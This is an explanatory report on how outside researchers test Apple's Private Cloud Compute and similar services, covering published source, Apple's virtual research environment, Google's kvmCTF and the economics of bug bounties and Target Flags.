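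The team's experiments on the long-lived access token show what source code and run-time tests can reveal together. CloudBoard's source includes code to verify the token's signature. A public standard defines the token's five fields: its type, a number called a nonce, a challenge, an identifier for the issuer's public key, and the signature. When the researchers filled the whole token with zeros, requests failed, so the nodes were checking the token. The researchers then zeroed one field at a time while supplying valid one-time tokens. The nodes rejected tokens with a zeroed challenge or key identifier, but accepted tokens with a zeroed type, nonce or signature, even when all three were zeroed at once.

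Examining the node's binary could explain why a bad signature gets through. A researcher would search the disassembled program, a readable listing of its processor instructions, for traces that survive compilation, such as error messages, fixed numbers and calls to a signature-checking library. The next task is to see what decides whether the program reaches that point. There are several possibilities:

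- The check is missing from the binary, so the published source does not match this release.
- The check is there, but a setting can skip it. The source and binary may then agree, and the explanation lies in the configuration, some of which Apple can change while a node is in service.
- The check runs, but the program ignores its result. This would be an ordinary bug.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the release in a virtual machine with a debugger attached. This doesn't show how Apple has configured its own servers, so they still need to test the live service. Source code can also reveal a check that does nothing, as happened with a 2026 flaw in how PCC nodes start up.

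On the user's device, the team found that the published source closely matched the shipped software for at least one interface. Thimble's source describes how apps communicate with privatecloudcomputed. The researchers wrote a chat program that followed this description, turned off two of the Mac's security protections so that it could use a restricted interface, and received answers from PCC. The source also explained the salt in the one-time tokens, which the public standard does not call for. These results support using the published code as a guide to the shipped program, but do not establish that the rest of the code matches.

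### How much an operator should publish

Operators can choose among several levels of openness, and each one changes what a researcher has to take on trust.

| Release | What researchers can do | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries only | Run and disassemble the production software | Their own reading of code whose purpose is hard to recover |
| Binaries and partial source | Read the central checks and use them as a map of the binary | That the source matches, and their reading of the remaining binaries |
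| Binaries and full source | Follow user data through the whole program | That the source matches |
| Full source and reproducible builds | Compile the source and compare its measurement with the log | The build tools and the hardware |

PCC is in the second row. Microsoft aims for the fourth row with a much smaller system, a signing ledger that records hashes and issues receipts as proof. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) lists the service's intended properties, which include an open-source, reproducible ledger and policy engine and the use of confidential computing hardware. An outsider could then compile the ledger's code and compare the result with what the hardware attests.

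Google began Private AI Compute with a private review by NCC Group, which read the source of the front-end server and examined the protocol that matches binaries to Google's transparency log. In its technical brief, Google calls this outside validation a foundational step and promises to add more transparency and attestation for independent checks later. Hired reviewers can read code that the operator would never publish, but users have to trust the reviewers' contract and judgement, and the next release may contain code that the reviewers never saw. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) bases its levels of transparency on whether the company itself, a third party or the wider community does the reviewing.

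The critic at flyingpenguin argues that without reproducible builds nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what a node runs. This is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from reading the source alone. Measurements and attestation still connect the published binary to the node, so a flaw found in the binary is a flaw in the software that Apple approved, whether or not the source matches. The lack of reproducible builds mostly adds work and makes a clean result harder to trust, because someone who finds nothing wrong in the source has to repeat much of the review on the binary.

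In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze argues that an operator could also provide that link without reproducible builds, by supplying the source together with a container holding the exact build tools. People could then trust the output even if it was not identical every time, but they would need some evidence that the build took place as described, such as a signed statement, and would have to trust whoever signed it. The post also gives a practical reason for wanting source. When a component moves from version 1.0 to 1.1 and its security version number stays the same, users cannot tell from the numbers what changed, but an expert with both versions of the source can read the difference.

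Operators have several reasons not to publish all their source code. Apple noted in its 2024 post that cloud providers often regard the details of their software as proprietary. The code that schedules work across thousands of accelerators affects what each answer costs, and a competitor could learn from it. PCC shares foundations with iOS, so publishing all its source would also expose part of iOS. Some components may belong to suppliers. Making a large system build identically on other people's machines takes engineering time, and the operator has to maintain the process with every release.

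Security is the weakest argument for withholding source code. Attackers can already download the binaries, and a well-funded team can reverse-engineer them. Withholding the source slows that team somewhat, but it is a greater obstacle for an academic or hobbyist who might have reported a flaw. Commercial secrecy is a better argument, but it applies to some components more than others. A competitor would gain little from a token validator, a log filter or the code that checks attestations, and users' privacy depends directly on all of them. Operators could release these in full, with reproducible builds, and keep the scheduling code closed.

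In May 2026 Apple went beyond partial source for some of its cryptographic code. It published its implementations of two encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, along with mathematical proofs that the code follows the standards and the tools used for the proofs. Cryptographic code is compact and has an exact public specification, so it is far easier to prove correct than a whole server. Even so, the release shows that Apple will publish important code when it wants outsiders to check it.

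A partial release would still leave out the source code of the inference engine, which handles every prompt in readable form. A leak there would be as serious as one in the log filter, and researchers would have to look for it in the binary, as they do now.

### Hardware and operations outside the published images

The published images cover PCC nodes, but not the load balancers, the gateways or the third-party relay. Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service and found that the gateway sometimes accepted used one-time tokens, which it is supposed to reject. Apple says that outsiders can audit the load balancer's choice of nodes statistically, so someone with enough samples could notice if it kept favouring a compromised machine. No software release could show whether Apple and the relay's operator exchange information about users.

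Publishing the software also gives little evidence of where the hardware came from. As the commenter mike_hearn, quoted on the same blog, explained in 2024, every attestation rests on a claim that a particular key was created inside a genuine chip, and a phone cannot test this claim. Someone who could certify a key held outside such a chip could use it to sign false statements about the software on a server. In ordinary confidential computing, one company makes the processor and has no access to customers' data, while another runs the data centre and lacks the signing keys. When PCC runs on Apple's own chips, Apple both makes the chips and runs the data centre.

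Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor is separate from the cloud operator, but that the situation is becoming more complicated as cloud providers make their own chips. Using independent vendors reduces the danger of deliberate forgery but does not prevent design flaws in their chips. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing and regards PCC as an advance on earlier systems, describes a growing record of vulnerabilities in confidential computing and hardware roots of trust with a limited shelf life.

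Apple's audit of PCC provisioning, the process that prepares new nodes for service, addresses part of the gap. The SOC 3 report for the year to April 2026 describes how nodes get their certificates at a signing ceremony, which may cover thousands of nodes and requires at least three separate teams. The teams confirm that their software toolkit is an approved version, then use it to automate most of the steps. Each node must pass five checks. The toolkit also requests the node's software measurements and compares them with approved values from the transparency log, the same log that the user's device uses. Other controls look for any certificates that the offline signing machines issued outside a ceremony, the kind of abuse that mike_hearn feared.

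The auditor's finding that these controls worked is useful evidence because bounty hunters cannot watch a ceremony or follow a server from the factory. Certifying a false node would now require several teams to fail or conspire without the audit detecting it. But Apple commissioned the audit and designed the process, and the auditor warns that controls may not stop every problem or every persistent attacker who combines advanced techniques with social engineering.

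Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide the physical security that the audit left out, and Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. The SOC 3 report is on Apple's website, but it is intended for Apple, members of its programme for security research devices, and its enterprise customers. Other people may read it if they accept terms under which they may not rely on it.

Apple issues a new audit report every quarter and had published four by July 2026. Each covers the preceding 12 months, so there are no gaps between audits. The period covered by the latest report ended before Apple announced in June 2026 that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet there.

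## The virtual research environment

Apple builds PCC images for server hardware that it does not sell, so researchers who download an image need another way to run it. Apple's virtual research environment (VRE) is a set of tools that runs a PCC release on a researcher's own Mac in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and disk. Apple first gave the VRE to outside auditors and selected researchers, then opened it to everyone in October 2024.

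The virtual research environment was the first for any Apple platform. According to The Stack's *Apple opens up new Private Cloud for security researchers*, Apple had previously sued Corellium, which offered researchers a similar product in its virtual iPhones, and settled the lawsuit in December 2023.

### What runs in the virtual machine

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and limits what each program may do. Everything above the kernel is userspace, including the programs that decrypt a request, run the model and filter the logs. According to Apple, userspace runs identically in the VRE and on a PCC node. Apple adapted the kernel and the boot process because a virtual machine lacks some of the hardware they are designed to use.

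The VRE provides substitutes for two pieces of hardware. A virtual Secure Enclave Processor replaces the Secure Enclave that guards a real node's keys. Apple says this opened the component to security research for the first time. The VRE also uses paravirtualised graphics to provide the graphics processor that the models need. The software in the virtual machine is designed to run in one and passes its graphics work to macOS, which runs it on the Mac's own chip.

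Researchers who build their own environments may have to do without parts such as an emulated Secure Enclave. *Emulating an iPhone in QEMU* (Cohen, 2025) describes running iPhone software in a general-purpose emulator that lacked one. Cohen's team did not know whether the iPhone's home screen could start without it. The relevant programs ran but got stuck in different places, and the team had to search system logs and reverse-engineer the programs to find out why.

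The VRE's hardware requirements are modest. At launch it needed a Mac with Apple silicon, at least 16 GB of memory and a preview of macOS 15.1, which Apple later released to all users. Lakr233's *vphone-cli*, a project that reuses parts of the VRE, lists two more conditions for starting this kind of virtual machine. The Mac's owner must turn on a setting called "allow-research-guests" in recovery mode, and the Mac must not itself be a virtual machine. A researcher who wants to rent a Mac must therefore rent a physical one.

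### A session with the tools

The six uses Apple lists for the tools follow one another naturally in an investigation. For example, a researcher might suspect that a release copies part of each prompt into its crash reports.

1. List the releases. The researcher finds the suspect release in the transparency log.
2. Check the log. The tools verify that its history is consistent, so the researcher knows that nobody has rewritten the entry.
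3. Download the binaries for that release.
4. Boot the release in a virtual machine.
5. Send a request to a demonstration model. The researcher puts a made-up word such as "quillmarsh" in the prompt, gets the program that handles it to crash, and searches the crash report and the outgoing logs for the word.
6. Modify and debug the software. If the word turns up, the researcher attaches a debugger, which pauses a program at chosen instructions, and looks for the code that copied the prompt. Disabling that code should stop the leak.

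A researcher who caused the crash with a debugger still needs to find a request, or some other event that could happen in production, that causes the same crash, because real attackers have no debugger on Apple's servers. The final demonstration should also use the unmodified release, since phones would refuse to send anything to a node running an altered one.

### The research variant and shadow tunneling

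PCC nodes lack many of the tools people normally use to inspect a server. In its June 2024 post, Apple said it had left out remote shells, which let administrators run commands on a distant machine. Their absence protects users but makes it harder for researchers to see what a running program is doing.

Apple's security guide has a page on a "research variant" for those who want to "dive deeper into PCC", according to the contents list ConductAtlas captured in 2026. A build with extra access for researchers can save weeks of work, but it can also contain flaws that the production release does not. A researcher can use the variant to find and understand a problem, then confirm it on the production release.

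The guide describes shadow tunneling as a way to replace "compute cloud apps with controllable proxies". Cloud apps are the applications that run on PCC nodes. The researcher decides how each proxy behaves while the software around it keeps running.

Replacing a node with a proxy is useful because PCC now has agents that coordinate tools on several nodes. Suppose an agent requests a description of a photo from another node. With a proxy in that node's place, a researcher could test how the agent responds to errors that a real image tool might rarely make, such as returning a description a thousand times longer than expected or one that belongs to a different request.

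The danger is that a proxy can do things no real app would do. If the agent crashes on an absurdly long description, the researcher has found a weakness in the agent. To show that it allows an attack on PCC, they must also show how an outsider could make the real image tool produce such a description, or take over the node where that tool runs. Even without this, Apple might want to fix the agent, because a system with several layers of defence should survive the failure of one.

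### Differences from a production server

A virtual machine on a laptop differs from a server in a fleet, and each difference can hide a real flaw or produce a fault that does not exist in production. The table gives examples that researchers and operators could check for.

| Difference | Real flaws the VRE could hide | False findings it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: virtual Secure Enclave, adapted kernel and boot process, shared graphics chip | Physical tampering, or a bug in the startup code of a real server | A crash in code that exists only to support virtual machines |
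| Load balancing: the researcher sends requests straight to the node | A way to steer one user's requests to a chosen server | A malicious request that Apple's gateway would have rejected |
| Neighbouring services: absent, or replaced by proxies | An error in how one node checks another's attestation | An attack that depends on a reply no real service would send |
| Production configuration: the researcher chooses the settings | A security check that Apple has switched off on its servers | A leak through an option that Apple never turns on |
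| Scale: one researcher and few requests | Two users' data getting mixed up under heavy load | A failure caused by the laptop running out of memory |
| Models: demonstration versions | A memory error that only a larger model triggers | A fault in how the demonstration model is packaged |

Tests in the VRE can miss flaws caused by production configuration. PCC accepted access tokens with a blank signature, and Dittmar and colleagues inferred that Apple had left the signature check off. If they are right, a researcher who ran the same software in the VRE with the check enabled would have seen it reject those tokens and concluded that there was no flaw.

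Scale is harder to deal with because some bugs depend on timing. For example, a server might store two users' answers in the same area of memory, clearing it between them. If the second answer arrives a few thousandths of a second before the clearing finishes, one user might receive some of the other's text. A researcher who sends one request at a time would never see this. They could simulate heavy traffic, but a laptop may not reproduce the timing of a busy server.

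Apple could help close some gaps by publishing more of the settings its servers use, and researchers can compare their results with the live service where the rules allow it. Tests on virtual hardware will always leave some doubt about real hardware, which is one reason Apple plans to open some real servers to researchers.

### From research iPhones to a free download

Apple already gave researchers special access before it built PCC. Its Security Research Device Program, which began in 2020, lends them iPhones whose chips have specially set fuses. Fuses are tiny switches that the manufacturer can set permanently, for example to control which software the chip will accept. Participants can open a shell on these phones, run any tools, choose the permissions of their own programs and customise the kernel. On an ordinary iPhone, a researcher would have to break several protections before starting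 work.

Applicants must have a record of finding security flaws, live in an eligible country or region, and not have worked for Apple in the past year. Apple lends the phone for a renewable 12-month term, and it must stay on the participant's premises. Anyone who uses it even to confirm a vulnerability must promptly report the flaw to Apple.

MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020) reported that the original terms also barred participants from discussing a vulnerability with others before its publication date. In return, participants got extensive documentation and a forum with Apple's engineers.

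Apple also has only a limited number of devices each year. For its 2024 programme, it took applications until October 31, 2023, and planned to notify successful applicants early the next year. It also offered phones to some university teachers, who could ask to authorise several people in a class or laboratory. For the 2026 round, Apple set a deadline of October 30.

Apple says the VRE builds on its experience with the research iPhones, and the VRE's source code is in a project called srd_tools, apparently named after the Security Research Device. Both the VRE and the research iPhones let researchers get around the locks on Apple's ordinary products. Because the VRE is a download, Apple does not have to ration it, select applicants or ask for anything back. However, it does not give researchers real hardware, so the research iPhone programme is still better in that respect.

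### Google's hosted target

An operator can offer researchers real hardware without lending any out, as Google does with kvmCTF. KVM is the part of Linux that lets one computer run several virtual machines, and cloud companies use it to keep customers isolated from one another. In an escape, an attacker who controls one virtual machine (the guest) gains control of the computer running it (the host). On a shared AI server, this could expose the prompts of everyone else using it.

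The participant reserves a time slot, logs in to a guest on a machine that Google provides, and attacks the host without putting any customer's data at risk. A successful attack gives access to a flag, a secret that proves to Google that the exploit works. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* quotes Google's description of the setup as a "lab environment".

When Google first announced the programme, it offered $99,999 for a full escape, as SecurityWeek reported. By the launch in June 2024, Google (2024) had raised the reward to $250,000, with smaller rewards for attacks that only crash the host or give partial access to its memory. Participants can also choose a host that runs KASAN, a tool that detects improper memory access in the kernel. Triggering a KASAN alarm earns a flag, so a researcher can prove some of the lesser flaws without a complete attack.

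To qualify, a flaw must be previously unknown and in KVM itself. Dark Reading's *Google Opens $250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor* notes that flaws originating in QEMU, the program that often supplies a guest's virtual devices, do not count. Google pays only for the end result of an attack, not for the steps along the way.

The top reward was still available two years later. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported on a flaw that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim submitted to kvmCTF. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Januscape* that the bug had been in Linux since August 2010 and let code in a guest corrupt the host's kernel memory on Intel and AMD processors. It had remained for almost 16 years in code that anyone could read, which is a good argument for paying people to attack a working system as well as publishing the source.

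A hosted target also has fidelity gaps. Arnold (2026) explained in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that Kim's flaw affects nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. A cloud operator that does not offer this feature may be much less exposed than the test host was. Google's choice of settings therefore affects which flaws participants can find, as a researcher's choices do in the VRE.

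The narrow scope can also exclude serious attacks. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes a 2026 escape that went through Linux's networking code without exploiting KVM. The researchers used data from the guest to alter a network packet's header after the kernel had already checked it. At first this revealed only 32 bytes of the host's memory, but they developed it into a full escape on their own test system. The consequences for a cloud customer would be the same as with a KVM flaw, but the attack would fall outside kvmCTF's rules.

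### Choosing what to build

An operator planning a research environment must first decide whether researchers will run it on their own computers or on the operator's. In a local environment, researchers can work for as long as they like, and the operator cannot watch their failed attempts. A hosted environment lets them use expensive accelerators and models too large for a laptop, and the operator does not have to give them the software. But researchers have to reserve time on it, and they may worry that the operator can record an attack before they are ready to report it.

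For a service like PCC, a local environment is the better starting point because researchers are mainly testing whether the operator can be trusted with user data, and they should not have to rely on the operator's machines to do so. A hosted environment makes more sense for studying attacks on accelerators or on the isolation between customers, because a copy on a laptop would lack the component under test.

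Selecting participants makes sense when there are only a few phones or servers to share, but less sense for downloadable software, since a capable attacker could get a copy from any participant. Requiring a track record would also keep out beginners, who have few other ways to build one. So Apple's decision to open the VRE to anyone seems right, although it probably brings Apple more reports from people who have misunderstood what they found.

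Stand-in models are enough for much infrastructure research. For example, if the program around the model writes prompts to a log, it will usually do so whichever model is running. Stand-ins are less useful for studying agents, because which tools are called and what data is passed to them depend on the model. An operator could keep its production model secret and still publish a stand-in that calls the same tools in the same format.

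Whether to allow modifications is easier to decide. Researchers need a copy of the software they can change in order to understand it, and an unmodified copy to prove what they found. Supplying both takes little extra work once an operator has built the virtual machine.

The hardest choice is how much of the fleet to include. When a PCC request went to a single node, one virtual machine covered the most sensitive part of its path. Now that nodes check one another and agents divide work among them, researchers also need to see how machines interact. Shadow tunneling helps with individual exchanges. A small virtual fleet, with a gateway, a load balancer and two or three nodes, would let researchers test whether an attacker can steer requests or get one node to trust another that it should reject. Apple would have to publish software from outside the trust boundary and keep all the parts compatible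 with each new release.

### Virtual iPhones from server parts

Researchers soon used components of the VRE to run a virtual iPhone on a Mac, a purpose unrelated to AI servers. Lakr233's vphone-cli does this by merging iPhone software with software from PCC's operating system and modifying the result until it runs. This is possible because PCC's operating system is based on iOS and Apple has already adapted it to run in a virtual machine.

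A virtual iPhone is attractive because an ordinary one is hard to inspect. Ellis's training slides on iOS research compare real iPhones, virtual iPhones and Macs as test devices, and list the need for a jailbreak, a way around the phone's restrictions, as a disadvantage of the real phone. A virtual iPhone can run on ordinary equipment. In *0x01*, jotals3 gives beginners a guide to the method using a 2022 MacBook Air. Someone Apple would turn down for a research iPhone can therefore get some of the same access without applying.

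The result is a less faithful copy than the VRE. Even the least modified version of vphone-cli makes 41 changes to the startup software, and the version with the fewest restrictions makes 112. Lakr233 advises against setting the phone's region to Japan or the European Union, because the virtual machine cannot pass the extra checks for those regions and apps will fail to install. A researcher unaware of this might mistake the failure for an iOS bug.

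In a related project, described in *Patching Metal Graphics into vphone*, zeroxjf (2026) found that Metal, Apple's system for programming graphics chips, needed a component that existed only inside a bundle of PCC system files. The component would not load after extraction, so zeroxjf wrote a replacement in about 230 lines of code. Flaws found on a virtual phone need to be confirmed on a real one, particularly if they involve graphics, startup or any protection that the project has removed.

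The researcher also takes on risk, because Lakr233's instructions require turning off some of the host Mac's protections. The more permissive of the two options disables most of them. Anyone who tries this should use a spare Mac with no personal data on it.

Operators should expect this kind of reuse when they decide what to publish. Parts of a research environment may reveal how their other products work, and a licence will not stop everyone from reverse engineering them. Attackers and bounty hunters can both use a virtual iPhone to develop exploits. But well-funded attackers could already buy or build tools for studying iPhones, so the new access probably helps students and independent researchers more. Apple stands to gain if they report what they find, and its general bounty already covers iOS.

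## Setting rewards and proving impact

Anyone with a suitable Mac can download Apple's research environment for free, but looking for a flaw can still take months and may turn up nothing. The reward has to make that risk worthwhile. When Apple opened the PCC bounty in October 2024, it listed five maximum awards.

| Attacker's starting point | What the researcher must demonstrate | Maximum award |
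|---|---|---|
| Remote | Running any code with any entitlements, the permissions that Apple's systems grant to a program | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Getting a user's request data, or sensitive details of the requests, out of the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Privileged network position | Getting a user's request data, or other sensitive details about that user, out of the trust boundary | $150,000 |
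| Privileged network position | Running unattested code | $100,000 |
| Not specified | Accidental or unexpected disclosure of data because of a deployment or configuration issue | $50,000 |

The award for getting request data out of the trust boundary is $100,000 lower for an attacker in a privileged network position than for a remote attacker. This is because the attacker in a privileged position already controls something on the route, such as a machine that passes traffic to the nodes, while a remote attacker starts with no more access than an ordinary user.

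The kind of access matters even more. A remote attacker who can run any code with any entitlements on a node could read every request the node decrypts and alter the answers. Apple pays four times as much for this as for a remote attack that only gets data out. For attacks from a privileged network position, however, it pays more for getting data out than for running unattested code. Apple says it reserves its maximum amounts for flaws that compromise user data and request data outside the boundary. A researcher who runs a strange program on a node but can't extract anything has broken one layer of defence, but other layers may still protect the data.

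Suppose fragments of prompts end up on a logging server outside the boundary. If Apple's staff caused this by choosing the wrong setting, the finding fits the $50,000 row. If an intruder on the internal network can trick a node into sending the fragments, it fits the $150,000 row. If a stranger can do it with a crafted request, it fits the $250,000 row. The same data is exposed in all three cases, but far more people can attempt the last attack.

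As of December 2026, Apple's categories page lists the same amounts with some changes in wording. The top award now requires "unsigned code execution" inside the PCC software image, where the 2024 table had "arbitrary code execution". This could matter to an attacker who takes control by chaining pieces of Apple's own signed code, a common technique. The page also no longer calls the PCC amounts maximums. A qualifying attack now "is eligible for" the stated sum. Apple has paid one of these sums in full at least once: Cyber Security News reported a $150,000 award for a 2026 flaw that, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), could let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information.

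### When a search is worth starting

A researcher who cares only about money should take on a target when

p × R − c > v

Here p is the probability of receiving the reward R, c is the cost of equipment and services, and v is what the researcher would earn by spending the same time on the next best option.

Suppose a researcher who could earn $8,000 a month from consulting is deciding whether to try for the $150,000 reward. Every number in this example except the reward is invented. Without a research environment, the researcher needs ten months and $10,000 of equipment, mostly to get the server software running. With one, the project takes two months and costs $2,000.

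| Case | p | R | c | v | Gain or loss against consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research environment | 15% | $150,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | −$67,500 |
| Research environment | 15% | $150,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | +$4,500 |
| Research environment, scarcer flaws | 8% | $150,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | −$6,000 |
| Research environment, scarcer flaws, higher reward | 8% | $250,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | +$2,000 |

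For this researcher to break even, Apple would have to offer $600,000 without the environment but only $120,000 with it. The break-even reward rises again once researchers have found the easier flaws and Apple has fixed them, because the chance of success falls. At an 8% chance the reward is $225,000, and at 1% it would be $1.8 million. An operator whose bounty is working therefore has to keep raising rewards or making research cheaper, or the same researchers will gradually stop participating.

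p depends on the researcher finding a flaw, reporting it first and persuading the operator that it counts. Apple pays only for the first complete and actionable report of an issue, so a free research environment can lower c but also lower p by attracting competitors.

*No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from people who did the work but were not paid. The security researchers Mysk said they reported a macOS bug in October 2025, discussed it with Apple at length, and learned after five months that Apple considered it a duplicate. They received no bounty and said they would stop submitting bugs through the programme. They found it hard to believe that someone else had independently reported a bug that was present in every earlier release of macOS. Such coincidences do happen, and nobody outside Apple can tell whether this was one without seeing the other report.

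Tsai argued in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* (October 2025) that Apple's treatment of researchers had always been a bigger problem than the size of its posted rewards. Tsai wrote that Apple had a history of moving reports into lower-paying categories, delaying fixes and thus payments, and withholding money until the press took an interest. Satisfied researchers have less reason to post about their experience, so we can't tell from these accounts how often this happens. Apple (2025) says it has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, which averages about $44,000 each, though several $500,000 awards pull the average up. Even an unfair reputation for not paying lowers p, the chance of payment a researcher expects for a valid report. A researcher who expects Apple to refuse one valid report in three should value a $150,000 reward at $100,000.

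Apple lets researchers reduce the risk by submitting part of an attack chain for payment straight away. They can then send the complete chain for a possibly higher award, provided Apple has not yet released the fix. The model also leaves out curiosity, publications and public credit, which may be enough to motivate a doctoral student whose university already pays for their time.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

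In July 2024 Google raised its main bounty's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The top reward for its most sensitive services went from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal records to measure the response. All six researchers had Google affiliations.

Their main dataset covers 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers submitted between January 2023 and December 2024. They left out bugs from grants and live events because grants and events often target top researchers. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes, for abuse and open-source software, which kept their rewards the same.

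Google raised the rewards for everyone at once, so Wang and colleagues could not compare randomly chosen groups. Instead, they looked for a change in the monthly counts around July 2024, when the rewards rose. A regression discontinuity fits one line to the counts before that month and another to the counts afterwards, then measures the jump between them. A regression kink measures the change in slope. The second method suits bug hunting because a researcher who starts work in July may have nothing to report until October.

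They also calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the average reward yields about 20% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
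| Top tier of targets | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The total rose by 37%, but Wang and colleagues could not firmly attribute this to the reward increase in either regression (p-values of 0.095 and 0.090). When they removed bugs in Google's cloud products, which made up about 40% of the original programme's total, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in top-tier and high-quality bugs remained. In the main analysis, top-tier bugs showed a jump and a steeper slope. Reports of exceptional quality showed only the steeper slope, and bugs that Google's reviewers rated high or critical severity showed neither clearly.

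There is therefore fairly good evidence that higher pay brings in better bugs, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The top-tier rates correspond to about six bugs in the 18 months before the change and twenty in the six months after it. Google also redrew its reward tiers at the same time, which makes the periods harder to compare. The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though their posted rewards stayed the same, so average pay is a noisy measure of what Google was offering.

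Veteran researchers were the main source of the extra high-value bugs. The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably, but a few of them were highly productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters are either professionals, who look for bugs where the pay is best, or incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product and report it if the payment justifies the effort of writing it up. Higher rewards mainly influence the professionals. The flow of high-value bugs seemed to slow later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found many of the bugs they were able to find, as the scarcity case in the model would predict.

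PCC is much harder to start testing than a Google website, which requires only a browser. PCC researchers have to reverse-engineer Apple's operating system and understand attestation. Very few researchers moved between Google's own programmes, probably because the software differs. A larger PCC award is therefore more likely to attract people who already study iPhones than web researchers, who would have to become experts on Apple's kernel.

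The elasticities themselves should not be applied to PCC, because they describe a percentage change in a steady flow of reports. For a target that produces only a handful of valid findings, one extra report could double the total. Raising a reward also doesn't help people who lack the skills or tools to begin. An operator in this position should probably spend first on documentation and a better research environment, and raise rewards once enough people can compete for them.

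AI tools may be drawing more people into bug hunting. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly because such tools became popular among bug hunters in 2025. A tool that helps someone read compiled server code shortens the project and so lowers v, but rivals can use it too.

### Target Flags

Operators also have to decide how much to pay for a finding, and researchers often disagree with them. In November 2025, Apple introduced Target Flags, which settle part of that disagreement with a test. A Target Flag is a marker in an operating system, and a researcher can capture it only by gaining a certain level of control. It resembles the secret that participants capture in Google's kvmCTF, except that the target runs on the researcher's own device.

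Apple's instructions describe two kinds. The first uses the commpage, an area of memory that every program can read at the same address. Each time the device starts, the system picks random numbers and stores them there. The researcher's exploit reads a number and uses it to show one of three levels of control over the program under attack:

- For register control, the exploit makes the program crash with the random value in one of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on.
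- For arbitrary reading or writing, the exploit makes the program read from or write to a random address.
- For code execution, the exploit makes the program jump to a random address and try to run whatever is there.

The kernel has separate numbers. In each case the program crashes in a predictable way, and the crash log records the registers and the address involved. Apple's engineers can see the chosen number in the log and check the result with the researcher's exploit. An accidental crash is very unlikely to leave the right 64-bit number in the right place. Exploits that control more than 32 bits but fewer than 64 can earn a partial reward.

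The second kind of flag covers Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC), the system that prompts users for permission before an app can access their photos, contacts or microphone. Apple added an entry to TCC's permission databases that grants no access. A researcher who can change its value from zero has shown that an attacker could forge real permissions, and a short command reports whether the database has been "modified".

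The reward depends on which flag the researcher captures. In December 2025, for example, AppleInsider's *Security researcher fumes at low macOS bug bounty awards* listed $10,000 for running code in Safari's web content process and $5,000 for arbitrary reading and writing there.

Apple normally decides on a reward after fixing the flaw, because its engineers may learn more about the impact as they work. It says it resolves most reports within 90 days. With a flag, the level of control is clear as soon as an engineer confirms the report, so Apple can notify the researcher and pay in an upcoming payment cycle without waiting for the fix. The researcher must still keep the flag secret until the fix is out. Earlier payment makes this uncertain work more attractive, particularly to someone who lives on bounties.

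A flag shows how far an attacker got, but not whether the flaw is new or usable in a real attack. Two people who exploit the same bug will capture the same kind of flag, so Target Flags would not have settled Mysk's dispute. Apple also requires a crash to be plausibly exploitable in a real attack, and generally does not reward some common types of crash even if they leave user-controlled values in other registers.

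Target Flags do not cover PCC. Apple supports them on iOS, iPadOS, macOS, tvOS, visionOS and watchOS, and does not mention them in its PCC rewards. PCC researchers must supply a detailed analysis of how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and Apple usually decides on payment only after the flaw is fixed. Apple said in 2025 that it would extend the flags to more areas over time.

Extending the existing commpage flags to PCC would help with only part of the reward table. The flags measure control over a program, which suits the two rows for running code, but the other three rows are about data. For those, Apple could plant a random phrase in a synthetic user's request and ask the researcher to recover it from outside the trust boundary. The researcher's own virtual machine would be a poor place for this test, because the researcher can attach a debugger and read the phrase directly. Apple would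 need to run the submitted exploit on its own machines, against an unmodified release, with a phrase the researcher had never seen.

### The November 2025 changes

Target Flags were part of a wider revision that Apple announced in October 2025. It raised the maximum awards for five kinds of attack, mostly on iPhones:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
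| Remote, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wireless, from nearby | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From inside an app's sandbox, the barrier that confines it | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses can take Apple's top payment above $5 million. Apple said the only system-level attacks on iOS it sees in real use come from mercenary spyware, whose makers spend millions of dollars chaining several flaws together, and it wanted to reward researchers for building similar chains. In the same announcement, it said awards would fall for kinds of attack that are rare in the real world.

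Some of the cuts affected the Mac. Csaba Fitzl, principal macOS security researcher at Iru, pointed out on LinkedIn that the award for a full bypass of TCC had dropped from $30,500 to $5,000. Awards for bypassing individual TCC protections had fallen from $5,000–$10,000 to $1,000, and the award for escaping the macOS sandbox had halved to $5,000. Fitzl said it felt as though Apple was admitting that it could not fix these problems or no longer cared about them, which was odd for a company that advertises privacy. Few people study macOS security, and Fitzl expected the lower awards to drive some away or tempt them to sell their findings.

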